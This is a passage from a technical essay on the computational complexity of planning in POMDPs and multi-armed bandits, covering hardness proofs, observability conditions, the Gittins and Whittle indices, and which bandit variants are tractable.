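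The problem belongs to PSPACE because a planner can follow the histories one at a time, keeping only the running totals along the current one. For the 20-step problem above, which has $4\times10^{15}$ histories, it needs to store only about 20 sets of totals. This takes little memory, although the calculation would take far too long.

To show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis start from quantified Boolean formulas, which put "there is" or "for every" in front of each variable. Consider this one:

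*For every $y$ there is a $z$ such that ($y$ or $z$) and (not $y$ or not $z$).*

The formula is true, because $z$ can always be the opposite of $y$. Reversing the order to "there is a $z$ such that for every $y$" makes it false, because a single value of $z$ would have to be the opposite of both values of $y$. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Their construction turns any such formula into a POMDP. At the start, the environment picks one of the bracketed clauses at random and hides the choice from the agent. It then goes through the variables in order. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable. The environment sets each "for every" variable at random, and the agent sees the result. At the end, the agent loses 1 if the hidden clause is false and nothing otherwise.

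In the first version of the formula, the agent sees $y$ and then sets $z$ to the opposite value, which makes both clauses true, so its expected loss is 0. In the reversed version, it must set $z$ before it sees $y$. If it chooses "true", the second clause is false whenever $y$ is also true. That clause is the hidden one half the time, so the expected loss is 1/4. Choosing "false" is no better.

The same reasoning works for any formula. If the formula is true, the agent can respond to every possible sequence of random values in a way that makes all the clauses true, so it can achieve a loss of 0. If the formula is false, every policy leaves at least one clause false for at least one sequence, and the environment may have picked that clause, so no policy can guarantee a loss of 0. A planner that could always tell whether a loss of 0 is possible could therefore decide every quantified formula.

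The agent must not know which clause the environment has picked. In the reversed problem, an agent that knew the clause could set $z$ to "true" for the first clause and "false" for the second, and it would never lose even though the formula is false. Hiding the clause forces the agent to choose values that make all the clauses true together.

The resulting POMDP is small. Its state only has to record the clause, the current variable and its value, and whether the clause is already true, so the number of states grows roughly with the number of clauses times the number of variables. With $n$ variables the process lasts $2n+2$ steps, the corrected figure from the one-line *Erratum*. Each state always gives the same observation, so the construction needs no noisy sensors. Lusena and colleagues note that noise adds nothing to the difficulty in general, because converting a POMDP with random observations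 into one without them increases its size only polynomially.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent most likely can't avoid the difficulty by consulting a compact table computed in advance, either. Even with unlimited time to prepare, an agent with polynomial memory and polynomial time for each decision could not, in general, carry out an optimal policy. A policy written out in full has an entry for every sequence of observations, which comes to about two million entries with two possible observations and 20 steps.

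### Planning without a last step

In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved a stronger result for infinite horizons. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP and threshold, whether some policy exceeds the threshold. The result covers four criteria: discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward per step, and the probability of avoiding certain states.

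Their proof uses an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton moves at random among a finite number of states as it reads a string of symbols, and accepts the string if it finishes in one of certain states. No algorithm can always tell whether an automaton accepts at least one string with probability above a given threshold. An agent that observes nothing and picks one action after another is in effect choosing a string for such an automaton, so a planner that could always answer the question about policies could also answer the one about strings.

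This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a 66-step plan is nearly as good as an endless one. A planner can approximate the discounted value to any desired accuracy by using a long enough finite horizon, because the rewards after $n$ steps add at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. But it cannot always determine whether the exact value is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold and the true optimal value are both exactly 5. With the discount factor of 0.9 from that example, a 132-step calculation gives the value to within 0.00001. But however long the planner continues, the threshold remains inside the range of possible values. If the value were even slightly above or below 5, a long enough calculation would show which, but the planner has no general way to tell an exact tie from a very small difference.

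Without discounting, the planner can't cut off the horizon this way, because rewards a million steps away count as much as the next one. For undiscounted criteria, Madani and colleagues extend the undecidability result to approximation. The diner who discounts her future meals can ignore undecidability for practical purposes, because she can cut off her horizon, but finite-horizon POMDPs are still PSPACE-hard.

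### Settling for less

If the best policy is too hard to find, the agent could look for the best one of a simpler kind, such as a memoryless policy, which depends only on the latest observation. A memoryless policy can perform badly, as in the earlier two-state problem, but it is short enough to write down.

Finding the best memoryless policy is still hard. Mundhenk, Goldsmith, Lusena and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, classified many versions of the planning problem by what the agent observes and what its policy may depend on. For memoryless policies, deciding whether any has a positive value is NP-complete. The proof again turns a formula into a POMDP. The agent observes the formula's variables clause by clause and answers "true" or "false" for each. A memoryless agent must give the same answer whenever it sees the same variable, so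 its policy is an assignment of truth values to the variables. It earns a reward only if that assignment makes every clause true.

Giving the agent a little memory does not remove this difficulty in general, because one can treat each combination of an observation and a memory state as a new observation, which makes the agent memoryless again. Some problems need very little memory. Lusena and colleagues mention a maze that an agent can navigate optimally with a single bit. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports that finding the best policy among those with a short description is complete for a class called NP<sup>PP</sup>. This class lies between NP and PSPACE, so the restriction probably makes the problem easier, though still hard.

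The other way to relax the problem is to accept a policy that is good but not optimal. The original PSPACE proof does not rule out that such a policy is easy to find. With 20 random variables and 50 clauses, a false formula might make the agent lose only once in 52 million runs ($50\times2^{20}$), and most people would accept a planner that overlooked so rare a loss.

Lusena and colleagues rule out much weaker guarantees. They define an *ε-approximation* as a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best possible value on every POMDP with non-negative rewards. Their results hold for every fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1, so they rule out even a guarantee of 1% of the optimum.

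| What the policy may depend on | What no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | A policy worth at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the best of its kind | P ≠ NP |
| Latest observation and step number | The same, even if the agent observes nothing | P ≠ NP |
| The whole history | An estimate of the optimal value to within the same factor | P ≠ PSPACE |

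In the last row, the algorithm only has to estimate the value, because the policy itself might be too long to write down.

The proofs turn a small difference in the probability of success into a large one. A formula with 10 clauses can be turned into a POMDP in which the agent sets the variables without observing anything and the environment checks one clause at random. If no assignment makes the formula true, the agent can still pass the check up to 90% of the time. A larger POMDP can put 100 copies of this problem in a row and give a reward of 1 only if the agent passes every check. The agent can then always earn the reward if some assignment makes the formula true, but otherwise its probability of earning it is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum would distinguish the two cases and therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

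When policies can use the whole history, the environment has to check the clauses after the agent and chance have set all the variables, but storing every value would take exponentially many states. The construction by Lusena and colleagues instead stores the value of one variable, hidden from the agent, and requires the agent to repeat the values during the check. If the agent contradicts the stored value, it receives no further reward. Over many rounds, an agent that misreports values will probably be caught, so misreporting does not increase its expected reward.

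An absolute guarantee, such as coming within 5 points of the optimum, is no easier if rewards can be arbitrarily large, because multiplying every reward by a million would make an error of 5 points negligible. This scaling argument fails when rewards must lie between 0 and 1. But *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites other proofs that estimating the optimal value to within a constant error is still PSPACE-hard in that case.

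These results all assume that certain complexity classes differ, but intractability is proven outright in one case, where a short description defines an enormous problem. For instance, 30 yes-or-no features give about a billion states. Lusena and colleagues show that, with such compact descriptions, finding a policy that scores within a fixed number of points of the best one is EXP-hard even for an MDP, where the agent sees everything. However, the time is measured against the length of the description, so this difficulty comes from the number of states, not from hidden information.

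### Conditions that make planning easier

The hard POMDPs in these proofs are unusual. Golowich and colleagues point out that in the simpler of the 1987 constructions, the agent observes nothing about the hidden state. This suggests looking for conditions that rule out such cases but that real problems often meet.

Planning can be easier when the agent can only reach a limited variety of beliefs. A *cover* is a set of beliefs such that every belief the agent might reach is close to one of them. If a small cover exists, the planner can use it instead of a grid over all beliefs. Dobson and colleagues credit Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007) with showing that approximate planning is efficient in this case. They also cite Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko (1996), who assumed that each state always gives the same observation and that only a few states share any one observation, so the agent never has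 to spread its belief over more than those few states.

Another condition is that each observation tells the agent something about the state. Golowich and colleagues call a POMDP *γ-observable* if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}b-\mathbb{O}b'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\mathbb{O}b$ is the distribution of observations when the state is distributed according to $b$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ substantially must therefore produce noticeably different distributions of observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets the condition with $\gamma=1/2$. The condition does not restrict how the state changes.

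With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $O$ observations and $H$ steps, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time

$$H\,(OA)^{\,C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is *quasipolynomial*, because the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of $n=1000$, a quasipolynomial cost such as $n^{\ln n}$ is about $5\times10^{20}$. That is a great deal more than $n^3$, which is a billion, but far less than $2^n$, which is about $10^{301}$.

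The algorithm needs to distinguish only the histories of the last few steps. If two agents start with different beliefs but see the same actions and observations, their beliefs soon become similar, provided the observations are informative. Golowich and colleagues prove that when one agent starts from a uniform belief, the expected difference between their beliefs after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\gamma^4)^tS$. This bound is loose, and for two states and $\gamma=1/2$ it takes 83 steps to fall below 0.01. The theorem is mainly about how the amount of computation grows, and does not by itself provide a practical planner.

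Observability is also a demanding condition. It requires at least as many possible observations as states, since otherwise two different beliefs would produce the same distribution of observations. Golowich and colleagues show that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, planning remains hard under the weaker condition that any two individual states give clearly different observations. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether a formula with three variables per clause can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables.

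Dobson and colleagues propose a condition that is easier to meet. A POMDP is *ρ-decodable* if there is a decoder, a rule for guessing the current state from the current observation alone, that is right with probability at least $\rho$ whatever the state is. The decoder may guess at random, so if each observation comes from at most two states, it can choose between them by coin toss, and $\rho$ is at least 1/2. Such a problem may have half as many observations as states, so it need not be observable. Every $\gamma$-observable POMDP, however, is at least $\gamma^2/9$-decodable. Decodability is also easier to check, since a linear program finds the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

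Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time

$$\text{poly(input size)}\cdot\left(\frac{C_1AOSH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho},$$

with constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. The idea is that if the planner knew the decoder had just guessed right, it could forget everything that happened before. It never knows this for certain. But over a window of about

$$w=\frac{2}{\rho}\log\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}$$

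steps, at least one correct guess is very likely. The planner keeps the history of this window, along with a rough probability for how long ago the last revealing step occurred. With $\rho=1/2$, 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the window is 43 steps long. Unlike the algorithm for observable POMDPs, this one works even if the agent's belief depends on events from long ago.

Even under these conditions, there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues prove that no algorithm for observable POMDPs can run in time $(SAHO)^{o(\log(SAHO/\varepsilon)/\gamma)}$, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm. Since observable problems with a fixed $\gamma$ are also decodable with a fixed $\rho$, the same limit applies to decodable problems. The upper and lower bounds are both quasipolynomial, but they depend on $\gamma$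 differently.

### Do these conditions help with bandits?

Dobson and colleagues do not apply their theorem to bandits, but we can calculate what it would give. If each of $K$ arms has one of $L$ possible success rates, the hidden state includes one of $L^K$ combinations of rates. In their model, the observation depends only on the current state, not on the action, so a bandit's state must also include the last arm pulled. The observation can include that arm too.

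Fix the last arm pulled. The decoder sees either a success or a failure. After a success, it names each combination of rates with some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The same is true after a failure. Its chance of being right about a particular combination cannot exceed the sum of the two probabilities it gives to that combination. Added over all $L^K$ combinations, these sums come to 2. At least one combination must therefore have a chance of at most $2/L^K$, and so

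$$\rho\le\frac{2}{L^K}.$$

A blind guess is right with probability $1/L^K$, so seeing the outcome of a pull can at most double the decoder's guaranteed chance of success.

| Arms | Largest possible $\rho$, 3 rates per arm | Largest possible $\rho$, 5 rates per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.0082 | 0.00064 |
| 10 | 0.000034 | 0.0000002 |

The true figures are even lower because outcomes are noisy. With two arms whose rates can be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the linear program gives $\rho=3/19$, about 0.16, instead of 0.22.

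For two arms with five possible rates each, 100 pulls and $\varepsilon=1$, the window $w$ is at least 265 pulls. That is longer than the whole problem, so the planner would keep the complete history and gain nothing. With 1,000 pulls, the window is at least 381 pulls, which is shorter than the horizon but still allows more than $10^{229}$ possible sequences of arms and outcomes. An exact planner that merges histories with the same counts needs only 42 billion beliefs. Each extra arm multiplies the window by about $L$, so the bound quickly becomes useless.

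More detailed outcomes would not solve the problem. Even if a single pull revealed an arm's success rate exactly, it would give no information about the other arms when the rates are independent. The decoder would still have to guess the other rates, so $\rho$ could be at most $1/L^{K-1}$. Observability fails for the same reason. Two beliefs that differ only about the new restaurant lead to the same observations whenever the diner eats at the old one.

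A small cover is more useful here. With two arms and 100 pulls, the agent can reach only 4.6 million beliefs, and these form a cover of themselves. The number is this small because the planner can merge histories with the same counts, and decodability does not account for this merging.

### What a worst-case proof leaves open

A hardness theorem applies to algorithms that must succeed on every POMDP. If P and PSPACE differ, any polynomial-time planner gives a wrong answer on some POMDPs, but the theorem does not establish how many, or whether anyone would want to solve them. Lusena and colleagues note that existing algorithms may be both fast and close to optimal on many problems, though without a guarantee. They suggest that testing planners on examples may be the most appropriate way to judge them.

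The theorems above do not show that typical POMDPs are hard. They use POMDPs constructed from logical formulas, and the problems faced by a robot navigating a building or a doctor treating patients need not resemble these. To show that typical POMDPs are hard, one would have to define "typical" by specifying a probability distribution over problems, then prove that planners fail on most problems drawn from it.

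It makes even less sense to call a single problem PSPACE-hard, because the term describes how the required computation grows over an unlimited family of problems. The diner with two restaurants and two evenings has one problem, which she can solve with a table of eight plans. A particular problem can still be far too large to solve exactly, but showing this requires an argument about that problem.

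The proofs also do not automatically apply to special cases of POMDPs, such as MDPs, which are solvable in polynomial time. In the PSPACE construction, the agent's choices affect whether the hidden clause is already true, and its later choices have to fit the earlier ones. In the basic bandit, the hidden success rates stay the same whatever the agent does, so the construction does not show that bandits are hard.

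## Are bandit problems themselves intractable?

Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, in the chapter "Cognitive biases and bounded rationality" of their online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, write that "the simplest POMDPs, such as Bandit problems, are intractable" because the time needed to solve them grows exponentially, or worse, with the size of the problem. They cite the 1994 paper by Cassandra and colleagues and an early version of the undecidability result of Madani and colleagues. Both concern POMDPs in general, so neither shows that bandits are hard.

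The classical bandit problem is tractable. If the arms are independent and the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate forever, it can solve the problem by computing one number for each arm separately and pulling the arm with the highest number. Gittins and Jones published this result in 1974, when the problem had a reputation for being hopeless. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell a story about a well-known researcher who was asked how he would respond if told that someone had solved the bandit problem. He replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

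The result depends on several conditions, though, and some bandits that violate them are provably hard.

### One number for each arm

The number is the *Gittins index*. For an arm in its current state, it is

$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i r_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i\right]},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward from the arm's next pull but $i$, and $\tau$ is a stopping time. A stopping time is a rule for when to give up on the arm, such as "stop after the first failure", and it may use only what the agent has seen so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to that point, and the denominator is the expected discounted number of pulls. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) accordingly describes the index as the highest discounted average reward that the arm can give under the best choice of stopping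 time.

Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, introduces the problem with two arms whose future rewards are known in advance. The first gives 3, 10, 4, 9, 12 and 1, and the second gives 5, 6, 2, 15, 2 and 7. Assume that both give nothing after that and that $\gamma=0.9$. An arm's index is the highest discounted average reward it can reach over any number of pulls. The first arm averages 3 over one pull and $(3+9)/1.9=6.32$ over two, and its highest average is 7.25, over five. The second arm's highest average is 6.68, over four pulls. The agent should therefore start with the first arm, even though its next reward is 3 rather than 5. Always taking the larger next reward gives a discounted total of 45.4, while following the index gives 46.8.

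The index is also the sure payoff that would make the agent indifferent to the arm. Suppose the agent can switch at any time to an arm that pays $\lambda$ on every pull, and that it will never have a reason to switch back. Taking the sure arm at once is worth $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. Pulling the uncertain arm until $\tau$ and then switching is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i r_i\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^\tau\right]\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}.$$

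The second plan is at least as good as the first exactly when the expected discounted reward up to $\tau$ is at least $\lambda$ times the expected discounted number of pulls. The ratio above is the highest $\lambda$ for which some stopping time meets this condition.

The thresholds for the sure arm and the unknown arm in the earlier example (1/2, 5/9, 13/22 and 77/125) are the same kind of number, computed for one to four remaining pulls without discounting. With discounting and no last step, the index of an arm with a uniform prior depends on the discount factor:

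| Discount factor | Average number of pulls, if discounting is a chance of stopping | Index with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.621 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.703 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.761 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.870 |

The first value is from Gittins's 1979 paper, as reprinted in *Gittens Index* (2019). The last is from Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*. The other two come from solving the same indifference problem at 0.90 and 0.95. The expected reward of the next pull is 0.5 in every row, and the rest of the index is what the agent should be willing to give up to learn.

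Suppose the diner discounts by 0.99 for each visit and the old restaurant serves a good meal 55% of the time. She should try the new one. The new restaurant's index is 0.701 after one bad meal, 0.567 after two and 0.470 after three, so if her first three meals there are bad, she should go back to the old restaurant permanently.

### Why the highest index is the best choice

Because the arms are independent, the agent can keep a separate belief about each one. Surprisingly, the decision also splits up by arm, even though the value of testing one arm depends on how good the others are. Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, proved this with almost no algebra, and *Bandit theory part I* (2016) calls the proof "exquisite".

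If a casino charges a fee for every pull and lets the player stop whenever she likes, the *fair charge* of an arm is the highest fee at which she would be willing to play it. This fee is the arm's Gittins index, by the argument about the sure payoff.

The casino first sets the fee on each arm at its fair charge. If the arm does badly and its fair charge falls below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, so the player is again just willing to continue. If the arm does well, the casino leaves the fee unchanged. This fee, the *prevailing charge*, always equals the lowest fair charge the arm has had so far.

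Under any policy, the player's expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted total of the fees she pays, because each fee starts at the arm's fair charge and the casino lowers it only to the arm's new fair charge. She breaks even on average if she never leaves an arm while its fair charge is above its fee, since leaving then would mean giving up a favorable game.

The fees on an arm never rise, and they depend only on that arm's own results, not on when she pulls it. Because of discounting, the total is greatest when she pays the largest fees first, which she does by always choosing the arm with the highest prevailing charge.

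A player who always pulls the arm with the highest index stays with an arm while its index is above its fee, so she breaks even. She switches only when that index drops to a new low and another arm has a higher one, so she pays the largest fees first. Her expected reward therefore equals the largest total of fees possible under any policy. Since no policy's expected reward can exceed its total fees, no other policy can do better.

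In Weber's example, the fee on the first arm is 7.25 for the first five pulls and then falls to 1. The fee on the second arm is 6.68 for the first four pulls and 4.37 for the next two. A player who follows the index pays these fees in descending order.

Frostig and Weiss (2016), in *Four proofs of Gittins’ multiarmed bandit theorem*, compare this argument with three others. Its advantage here is that it shows where each condition enters:

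- The arms are independent, so pulling one does not change the fees on another.
- An arm stays as it is while the player is elsewhere, so she finds the same fee when she returns.
- Discounting is geometric, so a delay multiplies all of an arm's later rewards by the same factor and leaves its fair charge unchanged.
- She pulls one arm at a time, so she can pay the fees in a single descending order.
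- Leaving an arm and coming back costs nothing.

### What the index costs to compute

In *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, Edwards (2019) computes the index by comparing the uncertain arm with a series of sure payoffs. For each payoff, a small dynamic program determines which of the two the agent should choose. If it should pull the uncertain arm, the index is higher than the payoff, and otherwise it is not. Each comparison halves the index's possible range, so if the initial bounds are 0.1 apart, ten comparisons locate it to within 0.0001.

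A Bernoulli arm with a uniform prior can reach 5,151 beliefs in its first 100 pulls. Edwards reports computing the index for all of them in just over four minutes, looking 200 pulls ahead from each. Each trial covers 20,301 beliefs, and each index takes ten trials, so the whole table requires about a billion evaluations. For three arms, this saves little computation over ordinary dynamic programming, but the same table also works for ten arms, where ordinary dynamic programming is infeasible. Villar and colleagues add that a doctor using such a table need not fix the number of treatments in advance and can introduce a new one partway through.

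More generally, if each arm has a finite number $S$ of possible states, Scully and Terenin report that the best algorithm finds an arm's indices in less than cubic time in $S$. The classical bandit with such arms is therefore in P. For example, ten arms with 100 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, but calculating the indices separately for each arm takes on the order of $10\times100^3$, or ten million, steps.

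An agent can hold infinitely many possible beliefs about a Bernoulli arm, so the arm's index has to be approximated by stopping the calculation at some distant pull. This rarely matters because, as Edwards points out, a small error changes the agent's choice only when two indices are almost equal, and then the wrong choice reduces expected reward only slightly.

### Arms that give information about each other

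Suppose one of ten numbered slot machines pays a dollar on every pull and the other nine pay nothing. An eleventh machine pays one cent times the winning machine's number on every pull. With a discount factor of 0.9, each of the ten has an index of 0.53 at the start, while the eleventh pays at most ten cents. An agent that follows the index tries the ten machines in turn and collects a discounted total of \$6.51 on average. An agent that pulls the eleventh machine first learns which machine wins and collects \$9.06 on average.

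The index leaves this out because it includes only the value of what the agent learns about a machine's own future rewards by pulling it. Even if the agent recomputes the indices after each pull, with all the correlations included, it never pulls the eleventh machine, which is valuable for the information it gives about the other ten.

Finding the best policy for correlated arms is NP-hard. To see why, suppose a doctor treats 20 patients, one after another, who all have the same infection. The infection is equally likely to be any of 30 strains. Several hundred drugs are available, and each always cures three particular strains and never cures the others. This is a bandit problem in which the drugs are the arms, and they are correlated because their success rates all depend on the same hidden strain.

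Once a drug works, the doctor should keep using it. Until then she has seen only failures, so her plan is an order in which to try the drugs. Each new drug adds at most three strains to those already covered. At best, the first ten drugs cover all 30 strains without overlap, and she expects to cure 15.5 patients. If no such ten drugs exist, the best policy cures fewer on average. A planner that could compute the optimal value would therefore determine whether a collection of triples contains an exact cover, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

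Good approximations can be hard to find as well. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) study an agent that chooses a limited number of items one by one and sees the state of each after choosing it. They show that if the prior over the states is arbitrary, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable fraction of the optimum, even when the total reward is the sum of the items' rewards. Their result assumes that certain complexity classes differ. It does not automatically carry over to bandits, because an item gives its reward only once, while an agent can pull a good arm again.

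The index can still be useful when it is not optimal. Scully and Terenin apply it to Bayesian optimization, where an agent looks for the highest point of an unknown function and each measurement gives information about nearby points. They explain that the index accounts for correlations in past data but ignores those in future data. In the benchmarks they report, it matched or outperformed most other methods.

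### When the pulls run out

With a finite horizon, the beliefs still split by arm, but the decision no longer does. Suppose an agent has two pulls left and three machines:

| Machine | What it pays | Index with two pulls left | Expected total if pulled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | \$10 every time | 10 | \$20.00 if pulled twice |
| A | \$68 every time with probability 1/10, otherwise nothing | 12.36 | \$22.60 |
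| B | \$18 every time with probability 1/2, otherwise nothing | 12 | \$23.00 |

The index here is the same ratio as before, but without discounting and with the stopping time limited to two pulls. For machine A, the agent expects \$13.60 over 1.1 pulls if it continues only after a success, which gives 12.36. For machine B, it expects \$18 over 1.5 pulls, which gives 12. The index rule therefore chooses A, but starting with B and switching to the sure machine after a failure is worth 40 cents more.

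In an endless discounted problem, trying A first would only postpone B, and all of B's later rewards would shrink by the same factor. Here, trying A first leaves only one pull for B. The agent would have no chance to use what it learned from that pull, so B would be worth only its immediate expected payoff of \$9.

Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, corrects an earlier claim that the index rule is optimal for finite horizons. He notes that counterexamples with Bernoulli rewards have been known for some time, and that the rule is optimal in full generality only under geometric discounting. The finite-horizon problem is still easy when one of two arms has a known mean reward, as in the earlier example with the sure arm. Comparing the unknown arm's index with that mean is then optimal.

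The finite-horizon index falls as fewer pulls remain. For an arm with a uniform prior, Villar and colleagues give 0.856 with 80 pulls left, 0.811 with 40 and 0.500 with one. This fall can reverse a choice even if no new data arrive. Suppose one treatment has had one success and two failures, and another has had five of each. With uniform priors, their expected success rates are 0.40 and 0.50. With 80 patients left, the less tested treatment has the higher index, 0.655 against 0.638. With 40 left, the more tested treatment has a slightly higher index, 0.608 against 0.607.

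With several unknown arms, the agent falls back on dynamic programming over counts. This method becomes slow as the number of arms grows, but that does not prove that every method must be slow.

Hardness proofs do exist for *budgeted learning*, a close relative of the bandit problem. The agent has a limited number of test pulls, which earn nothing, and then chooses one arm to keep. *Approximation Algorithms for Budgeted Learning Problems* (Guha and Munagala, 2007) treats this problem as NP-hard and gives efficient policies that achieve at least a constant fraction of the best possible expected reward. Guha and Munagala later used related methods for several finite-horizon bandits with additional constraints. General POMDPs allow no such guarantee unless P equals PSPACE, so budgeted learning is easier to approximate, though still hard to solve exactly.

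The index theorem does not provide an exact solution for a finite horizon and many independent Bernoulli arms with uniform priors, and the hardness proof for budgeted learning concerns a different objective. Neither result settles whether this case is tractable.

### Arms that change while the agent is elsewhere

In the classical bandit, the new restaurant stays the same until the diner returns. If its chef may leave at any time, the diner's belief about the restaurant changes even in weeks when she eats elsewhere. A bandit whose arms can change when the agent does not pull them is called *restless*.

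Planning for restless bandits is NP-hard even when the agent observes every state and nothing is random. Suppose a nurse can see one patient an hour for 30 hours, and each patient on a long waiting list will recover only if she sees him at three particular hours. The patients are the arms, and their states change with the clock whether or not she visits. To save ten patients, she must find ten whose hours fill the schedule without overlapping. This is the same NP-hard covering problem as the doctor's, with hours in place of strains.

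In *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* (1999), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the stronger result that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as the finite-horizon POMDPs in their 1987 paper. The difficulty does not have to come from learning, as the nurse's problem shows.

Whittle proposed an index for restless bandits in 1988. He replaced the rule that the agent must pull one arm at every step with the weaker rule that it must pull one per step on average. The planner can enforce the weaker rule by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each pull, which lets it consider each arm separately. The *Whittle index* of an arm's state is the penalty at which pulling the arm and leaving it alone are equally good. The agent then pulls the arm with the highest index. For arms that do not change when left alone, the Whittle index equals the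 Gittins index.

Some arms have no such index. An arm has one only if raising the price never makes pulling worthwhile in a state where the agent would have left the arm alone at a lower price. Even when the index exists, the rule is generally not optimal. Villar and colleagues report that it has typically been close to optimal. They also cite Weber and Weiss's 1990 proof that it is asymptotically optimal under certain conditions. According to Scully and Terenin, newer policies based on similar ideas perform even better and under more general conditions.

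A finite-horizon bandit can be written as a restless one by including the number of remaining pulls in every arm's state, since that number falls whichever arm the agent pulls. Villar and colleagues note that the Whittle index always exists in this case. This index is the finite-horizon index from the three-machine example, so that example also shows that Whittle's rule can fail.

### Switching costs, simultaneous pulls and a choice of actions

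The Gittins index rule can be suboptimal when switching arms has a cost. Suppose arm A pays 6 once and 4 on every later pull, arm B always pays 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. A's index is 6 and B's is 5, so the rule pulls A once and then switches to B. If switching costs 2, this plan is worth 49.2, while pulling B from the start is worth 50. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) proves that no index computed separately for each arm is always optimal when switching is costly.

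Planning becomes NP-hard if switching arms carries a penalty that depends on the distance between them. Suppose each arm gives one large reward on its first pull and nothing afterwards, and the agent discounts so little that it hardly matters when it collects each reward. The agent should then collect all the rewards by the shortest route, which means solving a version of the traveling salesman problem.

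An agent that can pull two arms at once should not always choose the two with the highest indices either. Suppose two arms each pay 6 once, while a third pays nothing on its first pull and 12 on its second, again with a discount factor of 0.9. The indices are 6, 6 and 5.68. Pulling the first two together and then the third twice gives a discounted total of 21.7. Pulling the third arm alongside one of the others, then pulling it again with the remaining arm, gives 22.2, because the agent uses both pulls at the second step.

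The theorem also assumes that there is only one way to pull an arm. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with *Pandora's box*, a problem in which an agent pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. The index rule is optimal if the agent must open a box before taking it, but the problem is NP-hard if the agent may also take a box unopened, a hardness result they credit to Fu and colleagues.

In one example, a box contains 14 or nothing with equal probability and costs 1 to open. If the agent's best alternative is worth less than 2, it should take the box unopened. If the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, it should open the box first, and if it is worth more than 12, it should leave the box alone. The best choice for this box therefore depends on the other boxes, so the agent cannot find it by evaluating each box separately.

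### Which bandits are hard?

The classical bandit is an exception to two claims by Evans and colleagues: that optimal planning must consider every possible sequence of actions and states, and, in a footnote, that dynamic programming helps only to a limited extent. The Gittins index avoids planning for all the arms jointly. For a fixed number of Bernoulli arms and a finite horizon, dynamic programming alone solves the problem in polynomial time.

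Their claim is much closer to the truth for the bandit problems people face in everyday life. Restaurants change, a diner who tries one cuisine learns something about similar places, and traveling across town takes time. Each of these features violates a condition of the theorem, and the general form of each resulting problem is at least NP-hard. As with POMDPs, however, this does not make every individual problem hard.

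| Variant | Exact method | Cost of that method | Proven hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arms, endless geometric discounting | Gittins index | One calculation per arm, less than cubic in the arm's number of states | None: polynomial |
| One unknown Bernoulli arm and one known arm, finite horizon | Index that depends on the pulls left | Quadratic in the horizon for each sure payoff tested | None: polynomial |
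| $K$ unknown Bernoulli arms, $K$ fixed, horizon $T$ | Dynamic programming over counts | Roughly $T^{2K}$ | None: polynomial |
| Many independent Bernoulli arms, finite horizon | Dynamic programming over counts | Exponential if arms and horizon grow together | Not settled by the results above |
| Budgeted learning | Dynamic programming over joint beliefs | Exponential in the number of arms | NP-hard, but constant-factor approximations exist |
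| Correlated arms | General POMDP planning | Exponential in the horizon | NP-hard |
| Restless arms | Dynamic programming over joint states | Exponential in the number of arms | PSPACE-hard |
| Switching costs that depend on distance | Dynamic programming over joint states and the current arm | Exponential in the number of arms | NP-hard |
| Pandora's box with optional opening | Dynamic programming over joint states | Exponential in the number of boxes | NP-hard |

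## Which simple rules replace exact planning in bandits?

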